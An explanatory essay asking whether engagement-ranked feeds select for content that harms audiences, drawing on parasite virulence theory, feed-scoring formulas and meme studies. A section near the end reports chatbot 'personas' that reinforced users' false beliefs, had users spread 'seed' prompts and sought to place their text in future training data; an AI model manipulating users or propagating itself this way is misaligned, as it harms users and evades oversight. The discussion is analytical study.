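# Does selection for engagement make algorithmically ranked content more harmful to its audiences?

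## What is being selected, and what would count as greater harm?

Engagement ranking orders a social-media feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, like, reply or share. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use some version of it for their main feeds. It is usually compared with the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. Creators see which of their items (posts, videos or headlines) do well, and they make more like them. This loop resembles natural selection closely enough to raise the worry that content might evolve to do more damage to its audience, as some parasites evolve greater virulence (damage to the host). Harm here means a loss to the person who sees an item, whether in wellbeing, accurate belief, safety or time they regret spending.

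### How a feed gets its order

A platform company wants advertising revenue and users who come back next month. These goals don't help much in choosing which post to show someone next, because nobody can trace next month's visit to a single post. But software can record likes, replies and finished videos immediately, for every item shown. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, gives this as the reason almost every large platform ranks mainly by engagement, meaning any score that depends only on users' moment-to-moment actions.

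X (2026) describes the procedure for its "For You" feed in the documentation to its public code. Software first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search picks out of the whole platform. It discards duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. A neural network then takes the user's history of likes, replies and so on and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different reactions. Most of these are signs of interest, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a pause to read. But the user might also tap "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. Each reaction has a weight, positive or negative, and the post's score is the weighted sum:

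score = weight₁ × P(reaction₁) + weight₂ × P(reaction₂) + …

The software lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. Facebook's 2018 formula, which Narayanan pieced together from leaked company documents, used the same kind of score but multiplied it by an estimate of how close the user was to the poster.

Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point and a reply 10, and three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. (The weights and probabilities are invented.)

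| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a neighbour's garden | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Insult aimed at the town's cyclists | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| Notice of a changed bus route | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the garden. Most replies to the insult would be angry, but the formula has a single entry for replies, so an angry reply earns the same 10 points as a kind one. If a reply earned less than 3 points, the garden would lead. The ranking also depends on which reactions count. If "not interested" had a weight of −20, with a 2% chance of that reaction to the insult and almost none to the garden, the insult's score would drop to 0.25, below the garden's. Real probabilities are much smaller. According to Narayanan's figures, users engage with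 fewer than 1% of recommended items on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

The weights that platforms use have changed considerably. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the first set Twitter published, in March 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that by August 2026 a reply was worth about ten likes, and that the largest reward listed, about 40 likes, was for a share in which the user copies the post's link. The weights have apparently changed again since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a user who follows the code releases, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72 points, enough to cancel nearly 79 likes, compared with −43.2 in August. Facebook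 made a sharper change. In 2018 a reshare had 30 times the weight of a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

So "engagement" covers several related targets, and people at the company choose among them. A study of Twitter in early 2023 and a study of X in late 2026 concern somewhat different selection pressures, even if both use the term "engagement ranking".

### What makes this a selection process

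Selection in the biological sense requires variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance. Online content varies widely, since a thousand people can report the same council vote as a joke, a lament or an accusation. Ranking then makes reach very unequal. Narayanan argues that a 10% difference in engagement between two items by the same creator can compound until the more engaging one has a hundred times the reach of the other. He cites figures from 2022 showing that a TikTok account's most viewed video had on average 64 times the views of its median video, compared with 40 times on YouTube.

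Inheritance here happens through imitation. An author or a rival sees that a post did well and writes another with a similar tone, length or way of framing a headline. YouTube before 2012 is a fairly clear example. The company ranked videos by how often users clicked on them, clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched its target to expected watch time.

Nobody has to intend such a result. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements that feature earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture counts as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks, and the data do not show which viewers recoiled. Ranking can penalise a harm only if the harm produces a reaction that the platform records and counts against the item.

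Engagement numbers are a poor guide to why a post succeeded, though. In 2016 researchers tried to predict a tweet's retweets from its content and its author's record. Narayanan reports that their best model explained no more than half the variance and did hardly better than a model that ignored the content. For any given author, the reach of the next tweet was close to random. Selection can still work despite this noise if there are enough items, and ranking is more accurate across many users than for a single user. But noise slows selection and can lead creators to copy features that had nothing to do with a post's success. Some creators respond by posting more often, at lower quality, which changes what the platform has to offer without particularly making it more hostile or false.

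Ranking can change both which existing items people see and what creators make, and these two effects can move in opposite directions. Suppose 5% of a platform's supply (all the items creators make, before any ranking) is hostile. A reverse-chronological feed shows 5% hostile items and the ranked feed shows 15%. Amplification, which is how much more of a kind of content the ranked feed shows than the comparison feed, is therefore threefold. If creators ignore how their items perform, these shares stay the same. If they learn from it, the hostile share of the supply might rise to 10% and that of the ranked feed to 20%. Amplification would then fall to twofold, so tracking it alone would suggest an improvement even though users of both feeds would see more hostility than before.

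### Four claims that need different evidence

The suspicion that engagement ranking makes content more harmful bundles together four claims:

1. Harmful items win more engagement. Testing this takes comparisons between items that differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible.
2. Engagement ranking shows people more harmful items. Here the evidence is a pair of feeds, ranked and unranked, for the same users at the same time.
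3. The supply becomes more harmful over time. This needs long-run data on what creators make, and some way to tell the effect of ranking from that of elections, wars or a change in who is posting.
4. Audiences end up worse off. For this, researchers have to measure people as well as posts, ideally after assigning them to different feeds at random.

The argument from selection relies on the claims in that order, and it can fail at any step. Even if harmful items draw more replies, a ranked feed may show fewer of them if they also draw enough blocks and reports, or if the company filters them out or lowers their scores. No one can work out exposure from the published formula, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes this point about paying subscribers, whose post scores Twitter multiplied by between two and four in 2023. Their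 reach might have grown by more or less than that, because scores affect reach only through a feedback loop between users and the ranking. Researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) had a similar complaint about the code that X released in January 2026.

Even if the ranked feed shows more hostile posts, people may not produce more of them. Many people post for their friends, have an employer's reputation to protect, or never check how their posts perform. And if people do produce more hostile posts, ranking may not be the cause. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out how difficult it is to separate the effects of ranking from the effects of what users create, watch and share across several platforms at once.

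A more harmful supply need not leave audiences worse off, since most people see little of it. Instagram reported that users in 2016 were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that covers only accounts they followed. People can also be unaffected by what they do see, or close the app. The last claim can be true even when the other three are false. For example, a feed of pleasant cooking videos can harm someone by keeping them up until two in the morning, even if no harmful content has spread.

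Null results generalize no better than positive ones. Platforms test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Both groups see content from the same pool, so if ranking has led creators to make coarser content, the comparison will miss that effect. Narayanan raises the same problem about damage to democracy, which would affect even people who never open the app.

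"More harmful" can mean more harm per view or more harm in total. If a feed becomes nastier and its users halve their time on it, the average view does more damage, but the total damage may fall. Virulence in a parasite is closer to harm per view, because it describes what an infection does to a host, regardless of how many hosts are infected.

### Ways of measuring harm

Researchers have no single gauge of harm, and the ones they use can disagree about the same item.

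A toxicity score comes from a text classifier, software trained on people's ratings of comments to estimate how likely readers are to find a passage rude or abusive. The classifier can score millions of posts at little expense, so it suits questions about feeds and about supply. Because it scores wording, it will give a low score to a courteous post that recommends a useless cancer cure and may give a high score to two friends swearing at each other.

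Surveying the people who saw an item gets closer to measuring harm, but the result depends on the question. A survey can ask whether they want to see more like it (their stated preference), how it made them feel, or whether it is good for the world. Facebook asked users the last question, and in early 2021 it used the answers to train models that sorted posts into "good for the world" and "bad for the world". One reader could want a post, feel angry after reading it, and judge it good for the world. Stray and colleagues give the harder case of a user with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for such a person, a platform that honours the request does harm as measured by wellbeing, but not as measured by stated preference.

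Studies of political hostility measure either the contempt that an item expresses for the other side or the dislike that readers report afterwards, often on a scale from cold to warm. It is debatable whether either harms the reader. A partisan may enjoy the contempt, and most of the harm may fall on opponents or the country. If harm means a loss to the person who sees the item, hostility counts only when it leaves readers feeling worse or with false beliefs about their opponents. Otherwise it is a harm to society, which matters but needs separate evidence.

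Wellbeing surveys ask about mood, life satisfaction or symptoms of depression. They come closest to what most people mean by being worse off, but their results are the hardest to attribute to a feed, because sleep, work and family also affect the answers. Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on adolescent wellbeing as mixed, with both positive and negative effects found, and say the same of polarization. Toxicity in posts and wellbeing in users are different outcomes, so one study can correctly find more toxic posts in a ranked feed while another correctly finds no change in its users' life satisfaction.

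The timing of a measurement can matter as much as the choice of measure. When Facebook tested sending users more notifications, engagement rose in the short term but fell over a year. Most tests of ranking changes are shorter than that because the company wants an answer within weeks, so they usually can't detect a loss that users notice only after six months.

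## When do parasites evolve to do more damage to their hosts?

A parasite, like Facebook with its extra notifications, can gain in the short term and lose later. If it multiplies quickly, it infects more new hosts each day, but its current host may die sooner, and a dead host usually doesn't infect others. Biologists have disagreed for more than a century about what selection favors in such cases.

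For most of the twentieth century, the usual answer was that parasites become mild. The pathologist Theobald Smith gave an early version of the argument in 1904, reasoning that strains that kill their hosts cut short their own spread, so selection should remove them. *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* (2018) describes Smith's theory as more complex than its usual summary. But the summary caught on, and according to *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (Visher, Evensen and colleagues, 2021), it remained the conventional wisdom until the 1980s.

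Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023), in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, put the old argument that parasites evolve to be milder into equations. They find that it depends heavily on the assumption that a parasite's deadliness, its rate of spread and the speed of its host's recovery can each change without affecting the others. If that were true, a strain that killed less and was otherwise identical would always outcompete deadlier ones. In the early 1980s the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May, and separately the biologist Paul Ewald, argued that it usually isn't true, because a parasite has to multiply in order to spread, and multiplying damages the host. A very mild strain might therefore keep its host alive for years but infect hardly anyone. Under this trade-off hypothesis, a parasite that exploits its host more spreads faster but loses the host sooner.

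### The formula and its optimum

Anderson and May measured a parasite's success by the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

R₀ = βS / (μ + v + γ)

- β is the transmission rate: how often an infected host meets a given uninfected one, times the chance that a meeting passes on the infection.
- S is the density of susceptible hosts, meaning those who can still catch it.
- μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes.
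- v is virulence, the extra death rate that the infection causes.
- γ is the rate at which hosts recover.

The top of the fraction, βS, is the number of new infections per day. Dividing by μ + v + γ multiplies this by the average length of an infection, since an infection ends when the host dies of something else, dies of the disease or recovers. In the simplest models the strain with the highest R₀ eventually displaces all the others. (Strictly, R₀ is the value when nearly every host is still susceptible.)

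Everything else equal, a higher v lowers R₀. The trade-off enters when β depends on v. Suppose that transmission rises with the square root of virulence, so that β = b√v for some constant b. A strain must then become four times as deadly to spread twice as fast. Setting the derivative of R₀ with respect to v to zero gives

μ + γ + v = 2v, so v = μ + γ.

If μ = 0.02 and γ = 0.08 per day, R₀ peaks at v = 0.10 per day. At that value, infections last five days on average, compared with ten for a harmless strain. Selection would move v toward 0.10 whether the parasite started out milder or more damaging.

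The table shows this case with b = 2 and S = 1, alongside one in which transmission is proportional to v. The numbers are invented, and both cases give the same transmission at v = 0.10.

| Virulence v (per day) | Average length of infection | R₀ if β rises with √v | R₀ if β rises in proportion to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 days | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 5 days | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.40 | 2 days | 2.5 | 5.1 |
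| 0.90 | 1 day | 1.9 | 5.7 |

When transmission rises in proportion to virulence, R₀ keeps rising towards a ceiling of about 6.3. Each increase in virulence shortens the infection, but the faster spread more than makes up for it. If transmission rises faster than in proportion, say with v², R₀ has no ceiling. Selection then favours ever more damage until something outside the formula stops it, such as a limit on how fast the parasite can reproduce.

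A more general version makes it clear how sensitive the answer is. Shillcock, Úbeda and Wild (2023), in *Vertical transmission does not always lead to benign pathogen–host associations*, write transmission as β = m·vⁿ, where m is a constant and n is the percentage rise in transmission that comes with a 1% rise in virulence. For a given recovery rate, the optimum is

v = n/(1 − n) × (μ + γ).

With μ + γ = 0.10 as before, the optimal virulence is 0.025 at n = 0.2, 0.10 at n = 0.5 and 0.90 at n = 0.9. There is no optimum at n = 1. Two parasites in identical hosts, one with n = 0.2 and the other with n = 0.9, could therefore differ 36-fold in virulence solely because their curves differ.

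The curve's starting point also matters. All these examples assume that a harmless strain doesn't spread at all. Suppose instead that it does spread, and that damage increases its transmission along a straight line with the same slope as in the table. If the harmless strain causes more than about 0.63 new infections a day, any damage lowers R₀, and the parasite should evolve to be mild, as Smith's followers expected. The trade-off hypothesis therefore allows for no damage, moderate damage or as much as possible, depending on the curve.

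Most theorists assume a curve that flattens out. O'Neill, White and colleagues (2025) follow earlier studies in making this assumption in *Superspreading and the evolution of virulence*, and note that it ensures that evolution settles at a stable level. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it means that a peak in the model isn't evidence that one exists in nature.

Selection can also favor more damaging parasites without any gain in transmission. If the immune system clears slow-growing parasites easily, a faster-growing strain stays in the host longer, unless it kills the host first. In the formula, γ then falls as v rises, so the optimum can again be an intermediate value of v. Frank works through both this case and the usual one in *Models of Parasite Virulence* (1996).

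Frank also discusses bacterial meningitis, which doesn't seem to fit the theory. The bacteria that cause it usually live harmlessly in the nose and throat and spread from there in droplets. Occasionally a few get into the fluid around the brain, where they often kill the host. They are unlikely to reach anyone else from there, so the damage gains them nothing. Frank's answer is that selection acts on the average outcome of an infection, which is mild. The theory can therefore be right about the average infection but of very little use in explaining rare catastrophes.

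### How the parasite travels

The formula describes direct transmission, from one host to another by contact. Harming the host limits this kind of spread, because a host who is dead or too ill to get out of bed meets few others. Ewald predicted that parasites that spread in other ways could evolve to do more damage. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, reviewed the models and experiments on this prediction. How well it holds up varies a good deal between routes of transmission.

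**Through the environment.** A parasite that can survive for months in water or on a surface can wait for its next host after its current one dies, so it may evolve to do more damage. Biologists call this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. In the first formal models, it held only while an epidemic was still growing or shrinking. In later models, it held more widely under several conditions, such as when the parasite spreads both directly and through the environment. Cressler and colleagues conclude that it holds under most assumptions theorists have tried.

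The evidence is mixed. Among 16 parasites of the human respiratory tract, those that survive longer outside the body, such as the smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium, also tend to kill a larger share of patients. But among 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survived less well outside the host. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, found a similar pattern within a parasite of mosquitoes: lines that grew faster and did more damage inside the insect survived less well outside it. If this pattern is common, parasites may face a tradeoff between durability and virulence, which is nearly the opposite of the Pharaoh's curse. Correlations across species can't show whether durability affects the evolution of virulence, because smallpox and the common cold differ in far more than their durability. Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment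 that had manipulated environmental transmission directly.

A vector is an animal, often a biting insect, that carries a parasite between hosts. A patient who can't get up can still be bitten, so Ewald expected vector-borne parasites to do more damage to their main host than directly transmitted ones do. He also expected them to do little damage to the vector, which has to stay mobile. Formal models have confirmed neither prediction in general, because the two routes also differ in how a host's infectiousness changes as the illness gets worse. Damage helps the parasite spread if the sickest hosts attract the most bites, but it may not if hosts are most infectious before they fall ill.

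Ewald found supporting correlations in some human diseases. But an analysis of insect-borne plant parasites found little sign of a trade-off between virulence and transmission. According to Cressler and colleagues, nobody had compared the harm a parasite does to its host with the harm it does to its vector.

**From parent to offspring.** A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring (vertical transmission) does well only if its host survives and breeds, so selection should make it milder. Most parasites that are passed on this way can also spread between unrelated hosts. In the models, as the parasite infects more hosts, fewer remain for it to reach by contact, so inheritance accounts for more of its spread. If every host is infected and no host can be infected twice, the parasite can spread only by inheritance.

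Experiments strongly support this prediction. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) passed three strains of cucumber mosaic virus through five generations of thale cress, a small laboratory plant. Some lines spread only through seed and others only from plant to plant. The team measured virulence as the share of seed weight that an infected plant lost. For two of the strains, five generations in seed reduced this loss from about 75% to just under 60% when the team tested the virus in the original plants. The third strain showed a smaller decline that could have been due to chance. Passage from plant to plant did not significantly change virulence.

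Among the descendants of the infected plants, the loss was only about a third, and Pagán and colleagues attribute part of this to evolution in the plants. Shillcock and colleagues built a model in which both host and parasite can evolve. A host that evolves faster recovery ends the infection early whatever the parasite does, so a parasite gains less by sparing it. In their comparisons, when every offspring of an infected parent caught the infection, the stable outcome (where there was one) was more virulent than with no vertical transmission. With other settings, the parasite became mild. Experiments over a few generations support the simple prediction that vertical transmission favors milder parasites, but it might not hold over a long period in which hosts adapt.

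### Why the start of an epidemic is different

R₀ counts all the new infections that a host ever causes and ignores how soon it causes them. While an epidemic is growing, speed matters. The number of infections with a given strain grows at the rate

βS − (μ + v + γ)

per day. Suppose that strain A has v = 0.10 and strain B has v = 0.40, that transmission follows the square-root curve with b = 2, and that S now stands for the share of hosts who are still susceptible. At the start, when S = 1, A grows by 0.43 per day and B by 0.76. Infections with B double in less than a day, while A needs more than a day and a half. B is winning, although its R₀ is 2.5 and A's is 3.2.

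As the epidemic uses up susceptible hosts, βS shrinks for both strains, but B still loses hosts two and a half times as fast as A. Once fewer than 47% of hosts are susceptible, A grows faster. If A settles at a steady level, about 32% of hosts remain susceptible and B declines at a rate of 0.10 per day. In this example, the virulence that gives a strain the fastest growth at any moment is S², which falls from 1.0 at the start of the epidemic to 0.10 at the end. The most successful strain in the first weeks can therefore be ten times as deadly as the one that eventually takes over.

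Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested the prediction with phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. The normal strain mostly lies dormant in the bacterium's DNA, which the bacterium copies each time it divides. A mutant strain mostly bursts the cell and releases new virus particles. The team mixed the two strains in equal numbers. When only 1% of the bacteria were infected at the start, the mutant's share of the virus rose for about seven hours, then fell as the infection spread to nearly every cell. When nearly all the bacteria were already infected at the start, the mutant's share fell from the beginning. Benhamou, Blanquart and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, later fitted a model to these measurements, which matched them better once it included the time an infected cell takes to burst.

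This result is clear, but it comes from a simple system with two known strains in a well-stirred flask and a virus that can no longer be passed to its host's offspring once it kills the host. Outside the laboratory the prediction is hard to test, because hosts evolve and medical treatment changes during an epidemic. The opposite pattern can occur when damage stops hosts from moving, as in one well-documented natural epidemic. In the 1990s a bacterium that causes severe conjunctivitis began to spread among house finches, a North American songbird. Visher and colleagues report that the milder strains spread fastest across the country, because very sick birds don't travel far, and that more virulent strains replaced them later.

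### Does the trade-off exist in nature?

The textbook case is the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in the 1950s to kill rabbits. It killed more than 99% of infected rabbits at first, but within a few decades strains of intermediate virulence were common. Anderson and May used these data to argue for an optimal level of virulence. However, they identified slower recovery as the benefit of virulence, and others added the link with transmission later, as *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* (2021) explains.

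Myxoma is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. A virus that kills nearly every host can hardly become more lethal, so a decline in lethality is by itself little evidence of where the optimum is. The rabbits also evolved resistance, and newer variants of the virus have become better at suppressing the rabbits' immune systems. Kun and colleagues add that very virulent strains still circulate, and that the simplest form of the theory doesn't cover myxoma because biting insects carry it.

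HIV allows a more direct test of the trade-off hypothesis. People with more virus in their blood are more infectious but fall ill sooner. Bull and Lauring (2014), in *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution*, cite population studies in which an intermediate amount of virus gives the greatest potential for transmission over the whole infection. Kun and colleagues list studies that found falling virulence in Uganda, no change in Switzerland, and rising virulence in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States. The hypothesis is consistent with all of these findings, since a strain might start above or below its optimal virulence, so such trends can't do much to confirm it.

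Probably the best single experiment used the house finch bacterium. In *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, Bonneaud, Tardy and colleagues (2020) took 55 samples of it from 20 years of the epidemic and put them into the eyes of finches from Arizona, where the disease had never arrived. Each infected bird shared a cage with a healthy one. The team measured virulence by the swelling around the eyes, and counted a bird as dead once it stopped trying to avoid a human hand, because a wild finch in that state would soon starve or be eaten. They scored each sample by multiplying the length of the infection by how quickly the cage-mate caught it. More virulent samples spread faster but lost their hosts sooner, and samples of intermediate virulence scored highest.

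The usual explanation is that more damaging strains spread more because they produce more parasites, but the number of bacteria in a bird didn't account for the link between virulence and transmission. The disease spreads through discharge from the eyes, so the symptom is itself the means of transmission. Transmission also rose linearly with swelling. A linear rise from zero would give no peak in the formula, but swelling isn't a death rate, and the length of an infection may drop sharply once a bird can no longer see.

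The curve differs among parasites. Ben-Ami (2017), in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, studied 938 water fleas infected with a bacterium that releases its spores only when the host dies. Spore numbers peaked in hosts that died at an intermediate age, levelled off or dipped slightly, and then rose above the first peak in the hosts that lived longest. Such a curve could eventually favour low virulence. Kun and colleagues examined a 2019 meta-analysis of the field and found that the link between virulence and transmission was based on nine studies. Neither that link nor the flattening of the curve that most models require was statistically significant.

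Part of the difficulty is that experimenters and theorists measure different things. Cressler and colleagues complain that few experiments record the death, transmission and recovery rates used in the formula. Weight loss and anaemia are easier to measure, but nobody knows exactly how they relate to v. Even the share of infected hosts that die is different from v. In the square-root example, this share is v/(μ + v + γ) = 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If hosts evolved to recover faster, so that γ rose from 0.08 to 0.18, the optimal v would double to 0.20 per day, but the share that die would still be 50%.

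This arithmetic leads to a more serious objection. With a curve of the form β = m·vⁿ, the share of hosts that die at the optimum is always n. Many common human viruses kill fewer than one patient in a hundred. For a virus that kills one in a thousand to be at its optimum, n would have to be 0.001, so doubling its death rate would increase transmission by less than 0.1%, which seems implausibly little. Bull and Lauring conclude that something other than host death must be holding back many of these viruses.

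Kennedy (2023), in *Death is overrated*, makes the same point with the common cold. Suppose that each patient infects one other person a day for five days. A mutation that raised this to 1.01 people a day ought to spread even if it also killed about 1% of patients, which would make the cold deadlier than COVID-19. No such cold has appeared. Kennedy argues that this is because damage reduces transmission mainly through changes in behaviour. Patients stay at home because they notice that they are ill or feel too unwell to go out, and other people avoid them. If D is the share of infections that hosts or their neighbours detect, and f is the fraction by which detection cuts transmission, then R₀ falls by the fraction f × D. If half of all patients notice their infection and halve their contacts, the virus loses a quarter of its R₀, as much as if it killed a quarter of its hosts.

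Kennedy's account could explain why mild human diseases stay mild, and it fits data on how much sick people and animals reduce their contacts. It assumes that deadlier strains are also easier to notice, and that hosts notice the infection while they can still spread it. Kun and colleagues point out that COVID-19 deaths generally come after the patient has stopped being infectious. If a variant killed more people at that stage, their deaths would not reduce its transmission. Unless the variant also made people visibly ill earlier, they would have no reason to stay at home while they were infectious.

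## Does the theory of parasites carry over to content in a ranked feed?

Most COVID-19 deaths come too late to slow the spread of the virus, and the harm a post does to its readers may also come too late to slow the spread of the post. A feed records a click within seconds, before the post has led to a false belief or a bad night's sleep. Other parallels between posts and parasites are looser. The table pairs the main terms of the biological theory with their nearest counterparts in a ranked feed.

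| Biology | Ranked feed | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | A format or idea that creators copy; each item is one copy | Creators can redesign it |
| Host | The user who sees an item, or the creator who copies it | In biology the same host suffers and spreads the infection |
| Transmission | Software shows the item to another user, or another creator copies the format | Most users never pass anything on |
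| Host death | Exit: the user leaves the platform or cuts down | Users can return, and exit ends their exposure to every item |
| Recovery | The user loses interest or mutes the author | Other authors can still reach the user with the same format |
| Virulence | Harm per view | Harm has no single gauge comparable to a death rate |

A single post is a poor match for a parasite because it can't change and goes stale within days. But creators copy formats from posts, such as a mocking tone or a story that withholds its ending, and these formats can evolve. Posts spread among viewers through ranking, while formats spread among creators through imitation. For a format, the counterpart of R₀ is cultural fitness, the average number of new adopters each adopter produces. For a post, it is the number of further views each view leads to.

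The analogy between parasites and content is weakest for the host. A finch with swollen eyes both suffers from the infection and passes it on, so harming the finch can reduce the parasite's spread. Under the theory, selection favors restraint only when the damage falls on whoever does the spreading. In a feed, a teenager who stays up watching videos suffers but doesn't make videos, while the creator who copies the format may be earning money from it.

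### How ideas travel

In *The Parasitic Meme*, the philosopher McGinn treats memes (ideas or habits that people pick up from one another) as parasites and concludes that they must be relatively benign, since a parasite needs its host. Most biologists held a similar view of parasites until the 1980s. The weakness in both views is that how much a parasite needs its host depends on how it spreads.

The biologist Jaroslav Flegr made that point about memes in a 2009 textbook, part of which is in English on the website Frozen Evolution. Like parasites that pass from parent to offspring, memes that children mainly learn from their parents should do little harm. Memes that pass between unrelated people can do more. Flegr expects the most harm from those that travel long distances, for example through the press and television, and appeal across cultures. He adds that harmful memes are favoured when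 war or disease shortens lives, because a meme then loses less by harming its bearer. They are also favoured when people are likely to catch a second meme soon after the first, because a meme that uses up its bearer quickly can then beat one that does so slowly. Memes that change easily should also do more harm, so Flegr expects religions with a fixed scripture to be less harmful to their followers than sects are.

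These claims follow the biological models fairly closely, but Flegr supports them with examples rather than measurements. One example is that aggression declined in the late twentieth century because people lived longer, which made harmful memes less successful. But less violence also lengthens lives, so the causation could equally run the other way. There are also obvious counterexamples. The post *Social Capital Paradoxes* points out that many good things spread between strangers too, and that free-market societies, where ideas travel widely, have higher social capital. HuffPost's *The Domesticated Human* observes that people imitate far more often than they have children, which should give memes an evolutionary advantage over people and make culture mostly parasitic. Smoking fits, but it has become less popular, and most of culture isn't like smoking, so a route of transmission that tolerates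 harm evidently doesn't have to produce it.

### Ideas that spread at their believers' expense

Boudry and Hofhuis (2018), in *Parasites of the Mind*, want to reserve the word "parasite" for certain systems of false belief. They take up the philosopher Ruth Millikan's challenge to explain how an idea could come to serve an end that conflicts with the ends of the people who hold it. Without an answer, they argue, talk of mind parasites is empty. They reject the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. They also don't count every practice that lowers biological fitness as a parasite, since a couple who use contraception may be getting exactly what they want.

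The main case in *‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) is the European witch-hunts, which killed tens of thousands of people between about 1430 and 1750. The paper describes how well the beliefs about witches fitted together. Witchcraft counted as an exceptional crime, so courts could use torture freely, and torture produced confessions. Witches were believed to meet at sabbats, so each suspect could name others, and to fly there, so the others might live in distant towns. In earlier trials suspects had usually named up to 20 accomplices. Around 1590, near the German city of Trier, one suspect named 60. Hundreds of people were burned, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

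Scholars long looked for someone who gained from the witch-hunts. Hofhuis and Boudry review the candidates and find that none holds up. The persecutors rarely got the victims' property, trials were expensive, about a quarter of the victims were men, and the documents show people who were sincerely afraid. They propose that versions of the belief that happened to generate more trials survived and accumulated without anyone designing the system, much as the rabies virus evolved to make dogs bite. The philosopher Mary Midgley had objected that witch-hunts can only be understood through human intentions. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that fear explains why people hunted witches, but not why the beliefs were so good at keeping the hunts going.

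This account is plausible, but it covers one case and was constructed after the fact. A stronger test would check whether panics stayed smaller in regions where the belief lacked one element, such as flight. The case does show that an idea can spread through people it destroys, since a suspect had to live only long enough to name others for the court to pursue. But selection was an attractive explanation for the panics because nobody benefited from them, and that isn't true of a feed. Platforms sell advertising and many creators earn money from views, so ordinary motives can explain much of what they do.

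### A forecast about AI personas

The most detailed recent attempt to draw predictions from parasitology is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), which is about chatbots. In 2025 some users began to report that they had "awakened" a persona, a character that the chatbot kept up across conversations and that often talked about spirals and its own consciousness. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands. Many of these users later posted manifestos written by the persona, along with "seeds", prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought most cases were parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs, but found that psychosis was the exception and that many cases were benign.

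Raymond Douglas's LessWrong post *Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what a parasitologist would expect to happen next. On this view the parasite is the pattern of text and ideas that gets copied, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona can therefore be kind, even sincerely so, while the pattern behind it spreads at the user's expense. Douglas then sorts the patterns by route:

- A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who keeps coming back, so it should become fairly mild.
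- A persona that gets its user to post publicly needs the user to function only long enough to post, so it can do more harm.
- A persona that spreads by getting its text into the training data of future models can do the most, since the user's condition after uploading the text is irrelevant.
- When chatbots pass a pattern directly to one another, nothing selects against harm to people.

Douglas sees public posting as a complication, because a visibly unwell user makes a poor advocate but a breakdown also attracts attention. Douglas also likens posting to transmission by a vector, but the prediction that vector-borne parasites do more damage has not generally held up in biology. A private relationship keeps a pattern going in one user, which lengthens the infection in the formula but may add nothing to transmission. If a persona never spreads beyond its first user, chance could determine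 how harmful it is.

Douglas named conditions under which the approach would fail. It would be evidence against strong selection if personas still looked much the same in late 2026, and the division by route would be of little use if individual personas used several routes at once. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an assessment, and the scattered evidence is not encouraging. Lopez had already found in 2025 that the same user and persona often combined several projects, such as spreading seeds, running a forum and writing for future training data. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* describes similar language across unrelated accounts and different companies' models. It also gives Lopez's uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, which is not many for selection to work on. Brinsa's *A Religion With No Church* (2026) says many of the accounts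 drew little or no engagement.

The forecast that public posters are harmed more than private users is even harder to check, because private cases are mostly invisible and people who post about a persona may have been in a worse state to begin with. Brinsa thinks the deeper risk is in private use, the opposite of what Douglas expects, but has no comparison of the two groups either.

A change in the number of cases wouldn't settle the question. Lopez traced the vast majority to one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which left ChatGPT in early 2026. Its removal could reduce the number of personas without any selection among them. It may also have dispersed the remaining personas. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on users who tried to recreate the model for themselves.

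### When software does the carrying

Flegr's broadcast memes and Douglas's uploaded manifestos can both spread without much further help from the person they harm. Items in a ranked feed need even less help, because the software shows them to strangers even if no viewer shares them. Neither Flegr nor Douglas extends this argument to feeds, so what follows is an inference from how ranking works.

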